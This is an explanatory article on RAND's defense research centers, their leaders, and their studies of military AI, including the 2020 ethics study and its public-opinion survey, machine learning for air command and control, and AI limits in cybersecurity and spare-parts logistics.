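# Leaders of RAND's Defense Research Centers and Their Military AI Studies

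## Who directs the centers and how a study comes about

RAND is a nonprofit research organization, based in Santa Monica, California, that studies public policy for governments and foundations. Two of its centers work mainly for the US military. Project AIR FORCE (PAF) serves the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force. The National Defense Research Institute (NDRI) serves the Joint Staff, the Navy, the Marine Corps, defense intelligence and the central offices of the US Defense Department ("the Pentagon"), which has also used the name Department of War since 2025. James Chow, an aerospace engineer, directs PAF. Anu Narayanan, a specialist in infrastructure, directs the RAND division that runs NDRI. Both centers have published studies of military artificial intelligence (AI), covering its ethics, what machine learning can do for airmen and intelligence analysts, and how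 ready the Pentagon is to use AI and drones.

### The centers and their sponsors

PAF and NDRI are both federally funded research and development centers, or FFRDCs, which a government sponsor mainly pays for and an outside organization runs under a long-term agreement. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when the government's pay and hiring rules made it hard to recruit the scientists it wanted. Gallo (2026) counts 41 FFRDCs in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service. Of these, 16 are under the Department of Energy and 10 are under the Pentagon. The 41 centers together spent more than $31 billion of federal research money in fiscal year 2024. Most are laboratories, but ten, including RAND's, are "study and analysis" centers, which produce advice.

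Federal acquisition rules let an agency set up an FFRDC only for a long-term need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as effectively. The center may see government and supplier data, including proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not. In exchange, it must work objectively and independently, stay free of organizational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its special access to compete with private firms for federal research contracts, though Gallo notes that its parent organization may still compete. Each agreement runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it after a review.

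RAND runs four FFRDCs, including one for the Army and one for the Department of Homeland Security. PAF, founded in 1946, answers to the Under Secretary of the Air Force. RAND divides PAF's work among four research programs. Strategy and Doctrine studies the geopolitical problems that affect air and space operations. Force Modernization and Employment assesses new technology and new ways of fighting. Resource Management looks for efficiency when money is short, and Workforce, Development, and Health studies the size and makeup of the workforce. Any of the four can take on an AI question, depending on whether the sponsor is worried about an adversary, a weapon, a supply chain or a shortage of trained people.

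NDRI is part of a larger unit, the National Security Research Division (NSRD). According to RAND's *About NSRD*, the division also works outside the FFRDC for the State Department, civilian intelligence agencies, the defense organizations of US allies and private foundations. So an NSRD report is not necessarily an NDRI report, and the Pentagon did not necessarily pay for it. The division's four programs are Acquisition and Technology Policy; International Security and Defense Policy; Navy and Marine Forces; and Personnel, Readiness, and Health. RAND lists AI among the emerging technologies the division studies, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer among the division's recent sponsors.

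### The directors

Narayanan came to lead NSRD after researching power grids and air bases. Her 2019 study *Valuing Air Force Electric Power Resilience* offered a framework for deciding which investments in reliable power matter most to military missions. A 2020 study compared two ways the Pentagon could deter attacks on the electric grid, and *Grounded* (2021) examined how exposed Air Force installations are to natural hazards. RAND's catalogue holds 28 works under her name. None of those selected for her profile page, RAND's *Anu Narayanan*, is about AI.

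Narayanan has a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University and previously held management posts in RAND's Army center and in PAF. She was associate director of NSRD for two years before becoming acting director in February 2026, and RAND appointed her director on May 26 (RAND, 2026). She still held the post on November 30, when RAND published an interview with her, *A 'Perfect Storm' of Security Risks* (2026).

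It is less clear whether Narayanan also holds the title of NDRI director. Her predecessor, Barry Pavel, was director of both the division and NDRI, according to the Warsaw Security Forum's speaker biography *Barry Pavel*. RAND's descriptions of Narayanan mention only the division. RAND's *Leadership* page gives the heads of the Army and homeland security divisions a second title, as director or acting director of the FFRDC they run, but lists no second title for Narayanan. The difference may be small in practice, since her division operates NDRI.

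Chow specializes in air combat. He has studied mixes of long-range strike weapons, aircraft survivability, electronic warfare and new roles for unmanned aircraft, and he built combat models for problems such as routing stealthy aircraft past air defenses. RAND's profile page, *James S. Chow*, lists one selected work, a 2005 paper on protecting airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. The page does not mention AI, although unmanned aircraft and combat modeling are closely related to it. From 2017 to 2020 Chow chaired the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, a federal committee that advises the service's leaders on science and technology. He was running PAF's Force Modernization and Employment Program when RAND appointed him director on September 27, 2021 (RAND, 2021). RAND's leadership page, parts of which were updated in July 2026, still lists him as director, and there is no sign of a successor.

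His predecessor was Ted Harshberger. The Potomac Officers Club's *Edward Harshberger, VP, Director of RAND Project AIR FORCE* describes him as leading 125 research professionals. Harshberger later became a vice president at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin (CSIS, *Ted Harshberger*). At NSRD, RAND appointed Jack Riley in January 2010 (RAND, 2010) and quoted him as director in June 2018 (RAND, 2018). Pavel seems to have followed Riley directly. Pavel had served on the National Security Council staff under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama and founded a strategy center at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Aviation Week's *New Positions, Promotions, Honors And Elections, Sept. 12, 2022* (2022) reported his arrival at RAND. His tenure ended by February 2026, when Narayanan took over as acting director.

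Of these five people, Pavel has the most visible public connection with AI. RAND's *From AI to the Arctic* (December 19, 2025) is an interview with Pavel about the future of security. In July 2024, Pavel was also on the program of a Washington panel about protecting AI systems. RAND's *AI Security* (2024), which advertised the panel, warned that AI models might soon be critical to national security and could do significant harm in the wrong hands. This was the organizers' case for the event, not necessarily Pavel's own position.

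Chow and Narayanan have said little in public about AI, so each center's view of it has to be found in its studies. At the top of the November 2026 interview, RAND lists the priorities as a stronger military, homeland defense and protecting American interests from the seabed to space. Narayanan does mention technology in the interview, saying that NSRD leads a quick-reaction team of FFRDCs and university laboratories that checks whether investments in critical technologies match what forces in the field need.

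The table matches some of those studies to the tenures in which they appeared. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) proposed a research agenda on how AI changes the risks from such weapons. It came out in April, while Narayanan was acting director. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) covered a RAND report that recommended building AI skills through short certificates that service members could accumulate over time. The report's subject fits PAF's workforce program, so the table lists it under Chow.

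| Unit | Director | Dates | AI studies and public events |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAF | Ted Harshberger | Until September 2021 | Ethics study (2020); machine learning for military planners (2021) |
| PAF | James Chow | Since September 27, 2021 | Limits of AI for warfighters (2024); AI and intelligence sense-making; AI skills in the Air Force (2026) |
| NSRD | Jack Riley | January 2010 to about 2022 | Assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI (2019) |
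| NSRD | Barry Pavel | September 2022 to early 2026 | Panel on securing AI (2024); interview "From AI to the Arctic" (2025) |
| NSRD | Anu Narayanan | Acting from February 2026; appointed May 26, 2026 | AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defense (2026) |

Much of what RAND publishes about AI and war comes from a third division, Global and Emerging Risks. RAND put Matan Chorev, a former State Department planner, in charge of it on March 12 (RAND, 2026). The division houses the Center on AI, Security, and Technology and the Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) The division's 2026 publications include a paper on US strategy toward superintelligence and another on what AI would mean for operations in a war between the United States and China,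 both listed on RAND's page *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*.

The division's funding also differs. RAND thanks philanthropic supporters for the division's work, including Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and the investor Jaan Tallinn, all prominent funders of research on the dangers of advanced AI. A RAND paper about superintelligence is therefore poor evidence of what the Air Force or the Navy asked RAND to study.

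### From a question to a public report

According to the U.S. Air Force's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of the service's budget request to Congress, a general officer or a civilian of equal grade must sponsor each PAF project and stay involved in it. A steering group under the Vice Chief of Staff, the Air Force's second-ranking officer, reviews and approves the research for the year. The Air Force requested $35.3 million for fiscal year 2020, made up of about $8.3 million for each of the four programs and $1.9 million for work that cut across them or gave the service quick help. Under Harshberger, PAF had roughly 50 projects under way at a time. That works out to something like $700,000 a project, though the budget and project count may not come from the same year.

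NDRI has many more customers, and each can bring its own question. According to Gallo, the center's primary sponsor at the Pentagon must approve any work before it goes on contract. Officials also set a yearly allowance of staff time for the Pentagon's FFRDCs, and the Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC)* acknowledges that sponsors usually ask for far more than the allowance permits. Some questions that service members wanted answered must therefore go unstudied, and there is no public list of them.

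Congress can also request a study, as it did for the 2019 readiness assessment through that year's defense authorization act. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* explains that lawmakers and the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, wanted to know whether the department could use AI effectively and safely or first had to take major steps.

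The centers tend to receive questions about AI in the military's own terms. Command and control, or C2, is the planning and direction of military forces by their commanders. An autonomous weapon can identify and attack targets without a human operator taking part in the decision. Much of the argument over such weapons concerns the person's role. A person in the loop authorizes each use of force, while a person on the loop supervises and can intervene. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons still counts a weapon as autonomous if an operator can override it, provided the weapon can choose and attack targets without further input once switched on. Human-machine teaming, which extends well beyond weapons, means dividing a task between people and AI systems so that each does part of it and responds to the other, as when an analyst checks the images that software has flagged.

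Once a project has approval, the research program assembles a team. RAND has more than 1,000 researchers across its divisions to draw on, so a team studying AI in intelligence work may include both engineers and political scientists. The team collects evidence, briefs the sponsor along the way and writes a draft. Peer reviewers who did not work on the project then read it. PAF's published reports commonly include a note that Air Force subject-matter experts also reviewed the draft. NDRI's reports instead include a note that the finished research went through a security review with the sponsor and the Pentagon's prepublication office before release.

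A sponsor can use a study for some time before the public sees it. The Air Force says in its budget document that PAF results will be circulated widely inside the Pentagon and deposited with its technical library, which qualified officials and companies can consult. RAND also runs an online portal for air and space research that requires a Pentagon email address and identity card. The ethics study, for example, was published well after the research was done. This lag matters in a field that moves as fast as AI, because a study's evidence can be a good deal older than the date on its cover.

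A director influences a study mostly at its start and end. When RAND appointed Narayanan, it described the job as overseeing the division's research, helping to shape its priorities, expanding work in areas of growing importance and making sure that sponsors get rigorous and objective analysis. Harshberger's biography also describes him as working closely with Air Force leaders to guide the center. A director can press a sponsor to take up a subject, move people toward it, and hold back a draft that fails review. The findings belong to the authors who sign the report, so the ethics study does not necessarily represent Harshberger's opinion of autonomous weapons, nor the readiness assessment Riley's opinion of the Pentagon.

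### Who chooses the questions

The obvious worry about this arrangement is that the customer both sets the question and pays for the answer. RAND acknowledges in its answers to frequently asked questions that client and grantmaker requests largely drive its topics, and writes that its staff work to understand "what our sponsors are eager to learn about". It also says there that it does not advocate for specific policies or political outcomes.

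Several safeguards address this worry. In the integrity statement in its publications, RAND (2026) lists a quality-assurance process, staff training on conflicts of interest, screening of projects for such conflicts and mandatory disclosure. It also commits to publishing openly and naming the source of funds. Jim Mitre, chief research officer since January 2026, oversees the divisions, and his duties include upholding standards of quality and independence, according to RAND (2026). The FFRDC rules add a legal duty of objectivity. The five-year agreement probably helps as well, because a center with years left to run can survive one unwelcome report more easily than a consultant who needs the next contract, although the center must still consider renewal.

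These measures protect a study's findings more than its choice of question. Peer reviewers can catch a weak inference or a missing caveat, but they come in after the sponsor has fixed the scope, and they have no say over the studies that no sponsor requested. RAND's *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* shows how much the scope can limit what a study has to consider. The Air Force asked what data, technologies, processes and policies it would need over the next decade for effective sense-making, the work of turning intelligence into an understanding of events. It wanted the study to focus particularly on combining sources to find and track targets. A team can answer that honestly and list every obstacle without having to ask whether faster targeting is a good idea.

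In its budget document, the Air Force values PAF's advice as "free from parochial influences", meaning pressure from parts of the service whose interests may differ from those of the whole, such as the fighter pilots' lobby or an office defending its program. That independence is worth having, but it does not extend to the Air Force as a whole, whose interest remains the standard for that advice.

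RAND's leaders are also close to their sponsors. Chow led the Air Force's scientific advisers before directing the center the Air Force funds. Mitre advised the Deputy Secretary of Defense on data and AI before taking charge of RAND's research standards. RAND's trustees include a former Secretary of Defense, Chuck Hagel, and a former chief scientist of the Air Force, Victoria Coleman. These careers bring knowledge and access that an outsider would lack, and they are not evidence that anyone has softened a finding. But they make it more likely that researchers and sponsors start from the same assumptions, which conflict-of-interest forms are not designed to detect. The best check in the current system may be a study requested by someone other than the office being studied, as when Congress ordered the readiness assessment.

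## The Air Force study of AI ethics and public opinion

The Air Force office that manages resources for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance commissioned PAF's main study of AI ethics in fiscal year 2017. The office wanted to know which military uses of AI were coming, what moral and legal problems they might raise, and whether American ethical concerns could give China or Russia an advantage. Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020) reported the findings in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. They worked from October 2017 to September 2018 and delivered the report that October, but it was not cleared for public release until March 2020. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge in the preface that new organizations and policies had by then made parts of the report out of date, so its account of weapons programs is best read as a description of 2018.

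### Interviews and weapons programs

The researchers first reviewed the literature on AI, the law of armed conflict and just-war doctrine (the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight wars). They then interviewed 29 experts, including military developers, academics, former Pentagon officials and retired generals. They asked 24 of them a common set of questions and spoke informally with the other five. Seventeen of the 24 specialized in AI, five in China and four in Russia, with some overlap, and 23 were men. The researchers asked about benefits and risks, then used short fictional scenarios to explore what might go wrong in particular operations. The experts disagreed about what AI is and how soon it might transform war. The benefit they named most often was faster decisions.

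The team found that the United States had worked on autonomy for decades but was quite reluctant to use it. The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against missiles and aircraft, has a setting in which it can fire unless an operator stops it. But the Navy withdrew a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for ships by itself, because it feared the missile would hit the wrong ones.

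China was developing robots and systems that combine data from many sensors to find hidden targets. Russia was putting more effort into electronic warfare, planning tools and disinformation. The researchers judged both governments less troubled by ethics than the U.S. government, but thought both had good reason to worry about weapons that hackers could take over or that behaved unpredictably. The team also looked for moral or cultural limits that one country could exploit in another, but found no specific ones.

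### Three groups of risk

Morgan and colleagues sort the dangers of military AI into ethical, operational and strategic risks. The ethical risks concern the law of armed conflict, human dignity, privacy and accountability. If a weapon chooses its own target and kills civilians, critics see an accountability gap, because the commander did not pick the target, the programmer did not pick the battle, and a machine cannot be punished. Under the Pentagon's law-of-war manual, the law binds people, not weapons, so whoever uses the weapon is accountable. The critics reply that it may be unclear who the user is, and Morgan and colleagues do not resolve the dispute.

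Operational risks are ways a system can fail to do what its commanders intended, through error, hacking or a bad interaction with other systems. In 2003, for example, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing two crew members. The study attributes this and similar incidents to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer without looking for evidence against it. People were supervising the battery and able to intervene, but their supervision did not prevent the deaths.

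The strategic risks, which concern whole countries, are that wars could start more easily, the weapons could spread to terrorists, and nuclear stability could be lost. One example is a "flash war", in which two armies' autonomous weapons might trade attacks before either government had decided to fight, leaving diplomats little time to intervene. Something similar happened in the US stock market in 2010, when automated trading systems reacting to one another at high speed drove prices down sharply within minutes.

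### What the survey respondents accepted

The team used the interviews to write a 26-question survey, with nine more questions about the respondents themselves, and gave it to about 2,500 people in the United States. One aim was to learn what policies the Air Force would need, and how it would have to explain them, to keep the public's support. The table gives approximate results for the main questions. Respondents not shown in the table neither agreed nor disagreed.

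| Proposal | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons | 53% | 22% |
| Continue investing in AI for military use | 63% | 16% |
| Use missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorization | 17% | 70% |
| Use such missiles close to civilians | 15% | 72% |
| Use a swarm of autonomous drones against enemy combatants | 45% | 33% |
| Use autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning without them | 40% | 36% |
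| Use autonomous weapons when the enemy is winning with them | 67% | 13% |
| Use software to locate enemy targets | 87% | 6% |
| Use software to recommend how to attack targets | 58% | 11% |

The majorities for a ban and for continued investment are compatible, because military AI includes much more than autonomous weapons. Someone can want to outlaw a missile that picks its own targets and still want better software for logistics. Most respondents (63%) thought autonomous weapons would be more accurate and precise than people. But 57% considered them ethically prohibited because nobody could hold them accountable, and 53% thought their development would make war more likely. Respondents with military experience were more supportive than others of both a ban and investment. The least acceptable idea in the survey was using AI to make fake videos of foreign leaders in compromising situations,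 which 76% rejected.

The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. They chose to take part, so they were not a random sample of Americans, and Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and better educated than the country as a whole. The reported margin of error, two percentage points on some questions, covers chance variation but not differences between these workers and everyone else. The national share in favor of a ban could therefore be well above or below 53%.

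Earlier polling gives the figure some support. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans through the polling firm YouGov and found that 55% opposed the trend toward fully autonomous weapons and 53% supported a treaty requiring human involvement in every decision to kill. Ipsos's *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) found that about six in ten adults across 28 countries opposed them. Campaigners against the weapons commissioned that poll. Its question was about using such weapons in general, so the result cannot show whether opposition would hold up against an enemy that already had them.

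A Mechanical Turk sample is more useful for comparing answers, because the same people answered every question. The two questions about a losing battle differed only in whether the enemy was using autonomous weapons, and support rose from 40% to 67% when it was. This is good evidence that respondents judged these weapons partly by what the other side did. In a 2016 survey by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, fear of foreign autonomous weapons similarly raised support for American ones, although he also recruited through Mechanical Turk. Answers to these surveys may not reflect how people would feel in an actual war.

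Morgan and colleagues have weaker evidence for their other conclusion, that people become more permissive when their own side is losing. They contrast the 40% who accepted autonomous weapons in a losing battle with the 70% who rejected missiles that strike without human authorization. But respondents were told explicitly that no human would authorize the missile strike. They were not told this about the losing battle, so some may have pictured an operator approving each shot. The drone-swarm question, which 45% answered in support, is a closer comparison because it also left the operator's role unstated and did not mention losing. On these figures, people were no more willing to use autonomous weapons when their side faced defeat by an enemy without them.

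Most of the questions also asked whether an action was "ethically permissible", which is a weaker claim than saying the military should take it. Even the investment question used this wording, so the report overstates the result when it says a majority believes the United States should continue to invest, since respondents agreed only that doing so is permissible.

### Software that advises

The high support for targeting software reflects a distinction the study takes from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel. "Autonomy in motion" means machines that act in the physical world, such as armed drones. "Autonomy at rest" means software that stays on a computer, such as a program that searches surveillance video for vehicles. Respondents were much more comfortable with the software, but their support fell as its role came closer to the decision to attack, from 87% for locating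 targets to 58% for recommending how to attack them. Nearly a third had no view either way on the recommendations.

The researchers concluded that few Americans would worry about projects such as Maven, the Pentagon's program for using AI to analyze drone footage. In 2018, however, more than 4,000 Google employees reportedly signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "warfare technology", and Google decided not to renew its Maven contract. The survey asked about an unnamed computer program and didn't describe how it might go wrong, so its respondents had less to object to than Google's employees did.

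Morgan and colleagues worry more about such software than their respondents did. They point out that intelligence passes up through several levels of command, and a senior officer may not know that a program produced part of a recommendation. The officer may believe that people used their judgment at every step when they mostly passed along a machine's output. A mistake in software "at rest" can then send people into lethal action.

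That possibility is part of the dispute over an American strike in February 2026 that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. US forces were using a Maven targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports that cited US officials and blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir has said there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, so AI's role, if any, remains unknown. Whatever the cause, an operator who authorizes a strike may have no practical way to check the information behind it.

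### The operator in the loop, and the exception

Morgan and colleagues nevertheless recommend that, in most cases, a human operator should authorize each use of lethal force. The operator can check that an attack is lawful and can answer for it afterwards. People also make different mistakes from machines, and an enemy has to use different methods to compromise people, so a person provides a check that additional software might not.

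The authors make an exception for some weapons, which they want to be able to work with the operator on the loop or with full autonomy. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may not have time to approve every shot, and jamming can cut the link between an operator and a drone. If an adversary starts using fully autonomous weapons, they write, US forces "should be able to match this escalation" within the law of armed conflict. They consider staying out of the competition unacceptable because it would "cede the field" to countries already developing dangerous systems.

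A policy of restraint that depends on a rival's restraint is coherent, but it is hard to know when the rival has abandoned it. The study explains that switching a weapon from human authorization to full autonomy may take only the push of a button or a software update, and that it may be hard to tell which mode an enemy is using. The study gives this as a reason to doubt that anyone could verify a ban. It is an equally good reason to doubt a policy of matching, because American commanders could not reliably tell whether the enemy had used full autonomy first. They would often have to act on suspicion, and a rival with the same policy would be just as suspicious of them.

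The survey makes this more worrying. If people elsewhere react as the American respondents did, a government could win public acceptance for autonomous weapons by persuading its citizens that the enemy was already using them. The authors warn of serious escalation when both sides have such weapons, and of a "race to the bottom" in which countries neglect safety to keep up. But being ready to match an enemy requires building fully autonomous weapons and training with them in peacetime, and rivals could easily take those preparations for the start of the race.

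The study also contradicts itself over the controls. It defines a fully autonomous weapon as one in which the operator cannot intervene, but its final recommendations allow full autonomy in some situations while requiring "in all cases" an override that lets commanders intervene promptly. The authors may have been using the term more loosely by the end, as the Pentagon does when it counts a weapon with an override as autonomous. Even so, the override would help least in the situations that justify full autonomy, when the operator has no time to react or no working link.

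Matching makes most sense in defense against incoming missiles and drones, where a delay could be fatal and the targets are machines. The survey found strong support for using drones against enemy drones that were attacking US troops. The case for matching is much weaker for attacks on people. When an enemy removes its own operators, American weapons do not get any better at telling civilians from fighters, and human decisions do not necessarily become too slow. According to the study, moving equipment or waiting for a munition to arrive often takes longer than deciding to fire.

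A narrower exception, limited to defense against machines, would keep much of the protection the authors want with less risk of escalation. Their exception extends to "force protection and mission success", which could cover almost any operation. To slow the race, they rely on diplomacy, including talks with China and Russia about safety standards and testing.

### Pentagon policy and the UN talks

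The study's preference for a person in the loop is stricter than the Pentagon's rules. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require an operator to approve each attack. The January 2023 rewrite, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, kept that standard. It requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

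American diplomats have defended the word "judgment" in talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Many campaigners prefer "meaningful human control", which the US delegation called subjective in 2016. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, the draft under discussion in 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control" over weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. In September the group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, the report sets out elements for an international instrument but doesn't decide what kind of instrument it would be. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, had called the draft elements a sufficient basis for negotiating binding rules.

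Autonomous weapons have become less hypothetical since 2018, when Morgan and colleagues wrote that there were no actual examples of fully autonomous weapons in use and involved in atrocities. The Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) describes autonomous weapons as "already a reality" and spreading fast. Its definition differs, since it includes any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, even under human supervision. But in a joint statement covered in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general also warned that countries were already racing toward greater autonomy.

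Support for a treaty has grown too. Campaigners counted 26 countries in favor of a ban in 2018. By halfway through the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 in favor of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The two numbers are not quite comparable, because a binding instrument could restrict some weapons without banning them all.

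The study predicted that countries would not agree on a ban or other regulation in the near term, and that prediction has been correct so far. After five days of talks, the convention's 128 parties agreed on November 21 to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an instrument, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some governments had objected to the word "negotiate". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak wording to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States and Russia, and notes that the agreement leaves open whether any future measures will be binding. The parties decide by consensus, so either country can block a text it dislikes.

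## What machine learning can and cannot do for airmen and analysts

In 2019 the Air Force Research Laboratory asked PAF how AI could help with command and control. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) compared games with the work of military planners and concluded that some systems built to win games might be of limited use to the Pentagon in their existing form. It had been natural to hope that the methods behind such systems would work for military planning, which also looks like a game of strategy. By 2019 programs had matched or beaten the best human players at Go, poker and the video game StarCraft II. Most had done so through machine learning, in which software learns a task from data or practice instead of following written instructions.

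### Why skill at games transfers poorly

The Air Force's air operations centers plan on a 72-hour cycle, but wars tend to move faster. In the 1991 Gulf War, 20% to 40% of flights changed between the first plan and takeoff. Staff managed to replan by hand, but Walsh and colleagues doubted they could do so against an enemy of nearly equal strength. Of the more than 700 technical requirements for the centers' software, 44% involved producing or changing something, such as an attack plan. The researchers saw these as the most likely uses for AI.

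The team listed ten features that can make a problem hard, including scarce data, unclear goals and high stakes. They rated each feature from 0 to 4 for ten games and test environments, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II. They then interviewed active-duty specialists and rated ten military processes the same way, from planning Tomahawk missile strikes to choosing new targets for nuclear weapons. The median game had 2.5 of the ten features, and the median military process had nine.

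The biggest practical difference between chess and military tasks is the data available. The rules of chess are a perfect simulation of the game, so a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every game. Personnel recovery, the job of finding and rescuing people stranded behind enemy lines, has no simulator, and the records cover only dozens of cases. Unlike the rules of chess, military conditions also change, as commanders revise the rules of engagement and an enemy jams sensors, sets out decoys and hides its forces.

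Games ranked as slightly harder than military planning in one respect, the pace of decisions. The two were about equal in complexity, meaning the number of possible situations and moves, because planners can ignore most low-level detail. Someone planning a Tomahawk strike, for example, sets waypoints but doesn't control how the missile flies between them. The huge number of possible moves that made Go a famous challenge for computers explains little about why planning a war is hard.

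### Matching a system to a problem

Walsh and colleagues next listed eight capabilities that an AI system might have. They asked a panel of 50 AI researchers how important each capability was for coping with each of the ten features of a problem. The panelists rated all 80 pairs, discussed the results online and then rated the pairs again. They judged the capability extremely important for coping with the feature in 36 pairs. They rated robustness, the ability to keep working reasonably well in unexpected conditions, extremely important for nine of the ten features.

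An analyst can use the pairs to score a system against a problem. The analyst multiplies the problem's rating on the feature by the system's rating on the capability for each important pair, then adds up the results. One of the study's examples is the master air attack plan, which assigns aircraft and weapons to targets. The researchers compared two ways of writing it. An optimizer (a "mixed-integer program") searches for the best overall plan. A "greedy" rule picks the most valuable assignment available, then the next, and never revisits earlier choices.

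| Capability | Meaning | Optimizer | Greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | Copes with bigger problems without needing far more time or memory | 0 | 24 |
| Data efficiency | Needs little training data | 36 | 36 |
| Soundness | Produces only plans that could be carried out | 20 | 20 |
| Optimality | Finds the best plan | 12 | 3 |
| Robustness | Degrades gracefully in unexpected conditions | 32 | 32 |
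| Learning | Improves with experience | 0 | 0 |
| Explainability | Lets an expert see why it chose a plan | 24 | 32 |
| Assuredness | Lets an expert confirm that it works as intended | 52 | 52 |
| **Total** | | **176** | **199** |

The panel tied computational efficiency to a fast pace, changing conditions and complexity. The air attack plan rates 2 on each of these three features and the greedy rule rates 4 for efficiency, so the greedy rule gets 2 × 4 three times, or 24 points. The optimizer rates 0 for efficiency and gets no points for it. The panel tied optimality, the optimizer's main strength, only to high stakes. The optimizer gets just nine points more than the greedy rule there, so the greedy rule scores higher overall, although it is the cruder method.

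That result depends heavily on one rating. If the optimizer handled bigger problems as efficiently as the greedy rule, it would score 200 and win by a point. Because the method adds up ratings, a strength in one area can also make up for a failure in another, even though a plan that arrives after the aircraft have left is useless however good it is. The method can also rank a weaker performer first. For chess, it gives an old search technique 85 points and AlphaZero, a much stronger player that taught itself, only 33, because experts can explain and check the older program more easily. Walsh and colleagues defend this by saying that they designed the method for real-world problems. They also want the Air Force to build and test the promising candidates, so the score is most useful for deciding what to test.

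They also rated ten AI systems. The four that learned averaged 0 out of 4 for assuredness and 0.8 for data efficiency, while the six that did not learn averaged 3.3 and 3.7. A planner who wanted software that could learn therefore had to give up much of the ability to check it. The researchers recommended combining methods, or giving AI only the parts of a job that suited it and leaving the rest to people.

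### Old data in cybersecurity

The Air Force then asked PAF what AI cannot do for people fighting a war. PAF answered in January 2024 with the five-volume *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. In the second volume, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) studied software that detects intruders on a network or identifies malicious programs. Such software learns from past attacks, but attackers keep changing what they do. This causes distributional shift, meaning that the data a system processes in use differ appreciably from the data used to train and test it.

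The researchers found this problem in standard datasets for both tasks. They recommend checking for it with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two sets of measurements, such as how long network connections lasted last year and this year. For any length of time *x*, let F_old(x) be the share of the old connections that lasted *x* seconds or less, and F_new(x) the same share for the new ones. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

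D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

D is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they do not overlap. If 80% of the old connections lasted two seconds or less but only 50% of the new ones did, D is at least 0.3.

A large D can be harmless, for example when connections last longer because staff have started making more video calls. D may also stay small during an attack if the intruder imitates ordinary traffic. Steier and colleagues therefore also recommend segmentation tests, which divide a dataset to show how a detector's performance changes over time. An organization can use them to estimate how quickly its data lose value and when it will have to retrain the detector completely.

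If only recent data are useful for retraining, the detector has fewer examples to learn from, which limits how good it can become. The estimate of shelf life assumes that attackers will keep changing their methods at about the same rate. An enemy might save its best methods for the first day of a war, when a detector with months of estimated life left could fail at once.

### Spare parts for the A-10

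The third volume has the series' most encouraging result for machine learning. When an Air Force unit deploys, it takes a kit of spare parts meant to last 30 days. The kit needs enough parts to avoid grounding aircraft, but extra parts waste money. The Air Force fills the kits using software that the Logistics Management Institute created in the 1970s, according to Aerospace & Defense Technology's *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Predictive Maintenance* (2024), an extract from the volume. The software predicts how many of each part will fail, subtracts the stock on the shelf, and estimates how many aircraft the shortages would ground. It then lists the purchases that would do most to keep aircraft flying.

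The first step relies on a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how often independent events happen in a fixed period. If a part fails λ times a month on average, the probability of exactly *k* failures in a month is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

An invented example shows why λ matters so much. Suppose a unit carries four spares of a part that fails twice a month on average, and can't get more or repair the broken ones. The probabilities of zero to four failures add up to about 95%, so the unit runs short about 5% of the time. If the true average is three, four spares run short about 18% of the time, and the unit would need six to get the risk below 5%. If the average is four, the risk with four spares is about 37%.

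Zhang, Ashpari and Jacques (2024) tested several machine-learning models on past records for the A-10C, a ground-attack jet, and compared them with the existing software, whose method predicted failures of many parts poorly. The learned model did better and was much more cost-effective as a result. But the researchers also found that the existing method could come quite close if the Air Force updated it with data. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from using the maintenance records, which the Air Force could do without adopting machine learning.

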